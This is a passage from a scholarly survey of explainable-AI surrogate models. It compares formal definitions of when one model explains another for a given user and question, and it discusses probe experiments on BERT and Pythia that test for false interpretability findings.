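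Link opacity stretches the usual meaning of "opacity", because the biologist may be able to follow every branch of the tree while part of the world remains hidden from her. The distinction is still useful for evaluating an explainer, because high accuracy in the Target-Explanans System does not show whether the explainer gives the biologist the causal information she wants.

Access opacity also varies with the level of description a person needs. We can describe a computer program by the functions it computes, by its procedures, algorithms and code, or by its physical execution on a machine. A biologist using a system to predict cancer may need only the functions, while an engineer checking its reliability may need the code. The same explainer, represented by the same Markov chain, can therefore be adequate for one and useless to the other.

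*Machine Learning Explanations by Surrogate Causal Models (MaLESCaMo)*, a 2023 project plan by Termine, Antonucci and Facchini, proposes using a surrogate to supply some of the missing causal information. Its example is Peter, a low-paid factory worker whose bank refuses him a loan. An ordinary counterfactual explanation might tell him to increase his income without considering that he would probably have to change jobs to do so. The plan is to create artificial cases near Peter's, run the black box on them and learn a graph of possible causal relations from the results. An expert then selects a fully specified causal graph compatible with the learned one, and the resulting surrogate is used to answer questions about what would happen if Peter's circumstances were different.

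The plan mixes a question about the bank's model with one about the labour market. Running the black box on artificial cases shows how its decision depends on job and income, but not how a job affects income in real life. If the sampling procedure varies job and income independently, the data will not contain the real effect of job on income, and the expert's choice among compatible graphs may not restore it. The plan reports no experiments that would show how serious this problem is.

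Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023), in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, formally define opacity relative to a user. An algorithm is opaque to a person at a given time if the person lacks justification for its input, procedure or output. In their example, a classifier recognises dogs by head shape, nose shape and whisker length, and a user shows it a photograph of a cat. The classifier may be opaque to her because she does not know that it uses head shape. It would be transparent to someone who knows this and also has justification for the procedure and the output.

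As with trustworthiness, the formula for justification is weaker than the verbal definition. It requires only that a person not disbelieve that the classifier's process leads to the output. Someone with no opinion about the output meets this condition, although in ordinary language she has no justification for it.

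## Formal definitions that include the user and the question

Suppose a formal theory labels every model as either a target or a surrogate, never both. This leads to a contradiction in the chain of three models described earlier, where b is a surrogate because it explains the neural network f and a target because the rules r explain it. The random forest in *ASTERYX* and the emulators of slow simulations cause the same problem.

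The contradiction disappears if the roles form a relation with three places:

S(s, t, c): model s serves as a surrogate for model t in context c.

The chain then consists of S(b, f, c₁) and S(r, b, c₂). These statements are compatible, just as a woman can be one person's daughter and another's mother.

### Properties of the relation

Four conditions capture most of what people mean by S(s, t, c):

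1. The question in c is about t.
2. Someone uses s to answer it.
3. On the inputs that matter in c, s and t disagree no more often than a tolerance set in c.
4. The person in c can follow s.

Conditions 2 and 4 include the user, as Páez's pragmatic account requires. Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models*, propose a similar relation, in which an agent B explains an agent A for an observer O if O perceives B as close to A and as less complex than A. The observer consists of a set of acceptable translations between kinds of data and a number for each building block of a model, which measures how hard the observer finds that block to handle. This definition does not include the observer's question, so a developer who looks for bugs and later checks for bias remains the same observer unless the translations or the numbers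 change.

Within one context, S cannot hold in both directions between two different models, because the question is about only one of them. It may hold in the other direction in another context. Some neuroscientists find a neural network easier to follow than a rule-based model, so for them the network could explain the rule-based model. Colombini and colleagues also let the distance between two models depend on the direction of comparison. In their example, a model that works with textual concepts is the surrogate for a classifier of handwritten digits. An image determines which concepts apply to it, but the concepts do not determine the image, so translating an image into concepts loses information needed to translate back.

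S is not transitive either. If b differs from f on 5% of inputs and r differs from b on a different 5%, both surrogates are within a 5% tolerance of their targets, but r differs from f on 10% of inputs.

A tolerance of zero would make agreement transitive, but few surrogates would meet it. Recording the size of each disagreement and adding them up is more practical. A developer who can accept 5% disagreement overall might allow 2% between f and b and 3% between b and r, measured on the same inputs. The distance that Colombini and colleagues define obeys the triangle inequality, so it supports the same calculation.

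### Interpretability for an agent

In a chain, different people or programs may use the different models. Ciatto, Calvaresi and colleagues (2020), in *An Abstract Framework for Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, allow for this by assigning an object X a degree of interpretability I_A(X), between 0 and 1, for an agent A that can be a person or a program. Nobody has to measure these numbers, since only their order matters. Explaining X means producing another object X′ such that

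I_A(X′) > I_A(X) for some agent A.

By itself, this would let a coin toss explain a loan model, because X′ does not have to resemble X. For models, Ciatto and colleagues therefore define two further properties. An explanation M′ of a model M is *δ-admissible* on a set of inputs Z if M(Z) and M′(Z) differ by less than δ. It is *ε-clear* for A if A finds some representation R′ of M′ more interpretable than the original representation R of M by more than ε:

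I_A(R′) − I_A(R) > ε.

A representation is a way of presenting a model, such as a plot of its decision boundary. Someone who cannot understand M can look for a better representation of M or for a new model M′. Replacing an eight-row table with the phrase "at least two of the three findings are present" improves the representation without creating a surrogate.

The definition of δ-admissibility has a flaw in its notation. M(Z) is a set of outputs, and for a yes/no classifier that gives both answers somewhere in Z, this set is {yes, no}. A classifier that always gives the opposite answer has the same set, so comparing the two sets would show no difference. The definition works if M(Z) is a list of outputs in a fixed order.

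In this framework, one model can be both a surrogate and a target, because an explanation of a model is another model for the same task and can itself be explained. For a single agent, gains in clarity add up along a chain of explanations if each step starts from the representation that the previous step produced. The total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step if the measure of difference obeys the triangle inequality, though the framework does not require it to.

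When a chain involves more than one agent, it can end with something less clear than what it started with. For congressional votes, a program can compute sufficient reasons more easily from the decision diagram than from the naive Bayes classifier. A person may prefer the resulting list of 506 reasons to the diagram, but may still find the classifier's 33 numbers easier than either.

The framework does not include the user's question. Suppose a patient asks why a model labelled her high-risk and then asks what she could change. The agent and the inputs are the same in both cases, so the same explanations are admissible and clear for both questions.

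### Translating before or after inferring

In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025) propose a test for interpretability, rather than treating it as a matter of degree without measuring it. A system is interpretable to users who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. In their example, Donald Duck has lost the manual for a thermostat with a wheel and a numeric display. He learns that wheel position 6 means "high heat" and position 4 means "medium heat", and that a display reading of 1 means he will be uncomfortable and 2 means he will be comfortable.

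Donald can now reach a conclusion about position 6 in two ways. He can translate the position into "high heat" and infer that he will be uncomfortable, or he can let the thermostat run and translate the reading of 1. *Inference equivariance* means that the two ways always give the same result. In the notation of Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, a model m is interpretable for a user with inference h and translation τ if

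τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

If this holds for only some inputs, the model is partially interpretable. The translation only has to work from the machine to the user, so positions 3 and 4 can both mean "medium heat", even though "medium heat" could then refer to either position.

A surrogate s adds a second condition. One translation τ connects the original model m to s, and another translation τ′ connects s to the user:

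τ(m(x)) = s(τ(x)) and τ′(s(z)) = h(τ′(z)).

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods complicate interpretability, because two conditions have to hold instead of one. But these two conditions imply a direct connection between m and the user:

τ′(τ(m(x))) = τ′(s(τ(x))) = h(τ′(τ(x))).

The user can therefore predict m by combining the translations. Someone who could already predict m gains nothing from the surrogate, but someone who couldn't may be able to manage the two steps separately. The derivation also shows that exact chains compose. If the conditions fail on some inputs, the earlier bound on accumulated disagreement applies to their failure rates, provided that the rate for s is measured on the inputs that τ produces.

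The surrogate s has both roles here, since it stands in for m and is also the model that the user learns to predict.

The equation alone does not guarantee that the user learns anything. Suppose τ translates every input as "a case" and every output as "an answer". A user who always predicts "an answer" will always be right. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable τ and h, but they require a sound translation to use words that apply to the same objects as the originals. For example, "red" can become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one". This condition rules out the translation above, because it turns "yes" into "an answer", which also applies to other outputs.

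Checking the equation for every input is usually impossible. An image of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and checking them all at a billion images per second would take about 40 trillion years. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* wrongly describes the number of possible images as more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰.

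### What a particular user can follow

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, keep inference equivariance but argue that predicting a model's outputs is not the same as understanding its internal behaviour. They also require an interpretable model to keep only the information the task needs, use variables that mean the same as the user's, and belong to a class of models the user can reason about.

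Their example of the last condition is a model whose answer is probably yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its probability of yes is

σ(α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

A student can reason only about models of the form σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). With α = 4 and β = −2, the student can match the model on three inputs by choosing w₁ = w₂ = 4 and b = −2, but then gets the last one badly wrong:

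| x₁ | x₂ | Model's probability of yes | Student's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 99.8% |

A researcher who can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) can match all four rows, because this term is 1 only in the last row, so it can correct the error there. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

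In the same example, with a threshold of 50%, no model the student can follow matches more than three of the four decisions. But if the student asks only about cases where x₂ is 0, a model with w₁ = 4 and b = −2 is exact. Whether S(s, t, c) holds for this surrogate therefore depends on the question, even when the user, surrogate and target stay the same.

The 2026 conditions exclude feature-attribution methods, including LIME. Barbiero and colleagues object that these methods work in the original input space and do not guarantee a smaller representation that keeps all the relevant information. The objection about the input space does not fit LIME for text well, since LIME replaces the document with a list of which words are present. The objection about missing information is stronger, because LIME's limit of K words may exclude relevant ones.

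These definitions describe the user in more detail than the question. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* applies its test both to observing variables and to setting them, so it covers some questions about interventions. But it has no separate term for the user's purpose or for which questions matter most.

### Questions as part of the task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes the questions in its formal definitions. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the large number of tests found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper argues that methods for explaining neural networks can produce similar false discoveries.

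It defines an interpretability task by three choices:

- μ is a probability distribution over questions about the target.
- E is the class of admissible surrogates.
- D measures the error between the true answer and the surrogate's answer.

For a target f with a specified distribution of inputs, a surrogate g has the risk

L(g) = average of D(q(f), g(q)) over questions q drawn from μ.

Here q(f) is the true answer and g(q) is the surrogate's answer. A question can be about f's output or about the effect of changing one of f's components. The best surrogate is the member of E with the lowest risk. If its risk is high, no surrogate in E answers the questions well.

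A task is *identifiable* if only one surrogate has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. The paper illustrates this with a system that copies an input X to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. Each candidate surrogate keeps some of the components and sets the others to 0.

| Components kept | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | Output for X = 0 with A set to 1 | Output for X = 0 with B set to 1 |
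|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (same as the system) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If μ contains only questions about ordinary outputs, three surrogates are perfect. Preferring the smallest surrogate leaves a tie between "A only" and "B only", and no rule that treats A and B alike can break it. If μ also includes questions about what happens when each component is set to 1, only the surrogate with both components is perfect.

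When at least one surrogate is perfect, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect surrogates but never enlarge it. Limiting the questions to those a particular user cares about can therefore make the choice of surrogate less certain. When surrogates tie, the paper recommends reporting all of their explanations instead of picking one arbitrarily.

Changing how often each question occurs can also make one of two equally imperfect surrogates more accurate than the other. The emulators x₁ + 0.8x₂ and 0.8x₁ + x₂ approximate the simulator x₁ + x₂ equally well if both inputs range evenly and independently from −1 to 1. If x₂ instead ranges only from −0.1 to 0.1, the first emulator's mean squared error is 100 times smaller than the second's. An engineer who asks only about designs in this narrower range has a reason to prefer the first emulator.

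### Experiments with randomised networks

In the paper's experiments, the surrogates are *probes*, simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. A probe that does better than chance may seem to show that the network learned the property. To test this, the paper also trained probes on networks with random weights. If k of B randomised networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

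p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

One experiment tested probes on the language model BERT using 1,000 film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model told positive from negative reviews better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on randomised models. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words occur in positive reviews. Beating chance was therefore not evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment. The result does not rule out that it had, because the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

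For grammatical categories such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised models. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from activations in Pythia-160m, another language model. This time, the randomised versions kept the trained word embeddings, the numerical codes the model uses to represent words. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the last randomised layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that, so they added to the information already in the embeddings.

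Comparing a probe's accuracy with chance tests whether the property can be read from the activations, while comparing it with the accuracy of a probe on a randomised network tests whether training made a difference. The accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question the researcher was asking.

### Chains and users in the same framework

A surrogate can become the target of another task if it is a computational system whose inputs have a known distribution. The risks of the two tasks add up only if the questions match and D satisfies the triangle inequality. Questions about f's components may have no equivalent for a surrogate with different components.

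The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice for D in research on neural network circuits, does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a small error at each step in a chain of models does not guarantee a small error overall. If three models in a chain answer yes with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.51 between the first two and 0.14 between the last two, but 1.61 between the first and the last.

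The framework does not represent the user, although a researcher can limit E to models that people can simulate in their heads. The paper explicitly excludes studies of what people understand. It also acknowledges that researchers could choose a task that favours their preferred explanation, and recommends that they report their choices so that readers can judge them.

### Audience, language and purpose

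Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation as a representation of a model M in a language L, for an audience A and a purpose P, and call (A, L, P) the explanation's context. They call a model explainable if some representation of it is accurate, uses a language the audience can understand, and achieves its purpose.

They also propose a test for *inherent* explainability, meaning that a model can be explained as a whole. The test divides the model into parts and requires a claim about what each part does, with evidence that the audience accepts. Further claims must explain how the parts combine, up to the whole model. Passing the test is sufficient for inherent explainability but not necessary.

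A linear regression with five features easily passes the formal test, because each coefficient has a simple meaning and the contributions add up. With 10,000 features, each coefficient is still easy to explain, but saying that "all 10,000 contributions add up" tells most people little about the model. Merry and colleagues admit that this statement formally completes the explanation, yet they later say that such large models are not inherently explainable. Their conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the audience and purpose, which are part of their general definition but not of the formal test.

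They also argue that dense neural networks fail because nobody can find meaningful parts in them. The better argument for this is that dense networks have no obvious boundaries between parts. The number of possible subsets does not explain the difficulty, because a small network with 336 connections and a regression with 336 features both have about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹ subsets, yet the regression is easy to divide into features.

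Merry and colleagues' main case study is PREDICT, a model that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. It has 12 predictors and three interaction terms. They wrote 12 explanations of single predictors, four of groups and one of the whole model. According to one, each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%, which would roughly double it over ten years. But age interacts with diabetes in the model, so its effect also depends on whether a person has diabetes. This shows why the test requires explanations of how the parts combine.

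They wrote the explanation for academics in computational fields who have experience with predictive models. It is good evidence that such readers can follow PREDICT, but they did not test it on doctors or patients, whose contexts differ.

The test can establish that a surrogate is explainable, which methods such as LIME usually assume. It does not compare the surrogate with its target, so the classifier that requires at least two of three findings would pass even though its output differs from f's when only x₂ and x₃ are present. A model can be both a surrogate and a target, because a representation of one model can be the model M in another explanation. Merry and colleagues give rules for combining the parts of a single model, but none for combining the errors in a chain of models.

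### What goes into the context

The definitions divide the context differently:

| Definition | User | Question | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombini and colleagues | translations and ratings of complexity | not included | distance that depends on direction |
| Ciatto and colleagues | degree of interpretability | only the set of inputs | difference below δ |
| Inference equivariance | translation and the user's own inference | predictions, and interventions in one version | equal results after translation |
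| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | only through the choice of surrogates | distribution μ | average error |
| Merry and colleagues | audience and language | purpose | accuracy, without a formula |

The context c in S(s, t, c) could combine these parts by including the class of models the user can reason about, the distribution of questions and a tolerance for errors. The student's local surrogate would then qualify for questions with x₂ = 0 but not for questions about all four inputs.

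In Watson and Floridi's explanation game, players work together to find explanations that are accurate, simple and relevant. *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes learning agents from explaining learning agents by whether they output an explanation. The distinction does not depend on the user.

### When fixed roles are enough

Within a single evaluation, fixed roles are simpler and lose no information. If every explanation has the same target t₀ and context c₀, "s is a surrogate" is an adequate abbreviation of S(s, t₀, c₀). The Target-Explanans System makes this simplification by fixing one target and a set of explainers. Proszewska and colleagues, for example, compared several explainers of the same network on molecules, so they had no need to repeat the target and context beside each score.

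Fixing the roles, inputs and tolerance in advance also stops a developer from waiting until the results are in to choose a context in which a favoured surrogate passes.

The exclusive labels are therefore right within a single context, where no model can be both the target and a surrogate for it. They don't prevent a model from being a target in one context and a surrogate in another. A theory with fixed labels can still describe a chain if, like the Target-Explanans System, it treats each step as a separate evaluation.
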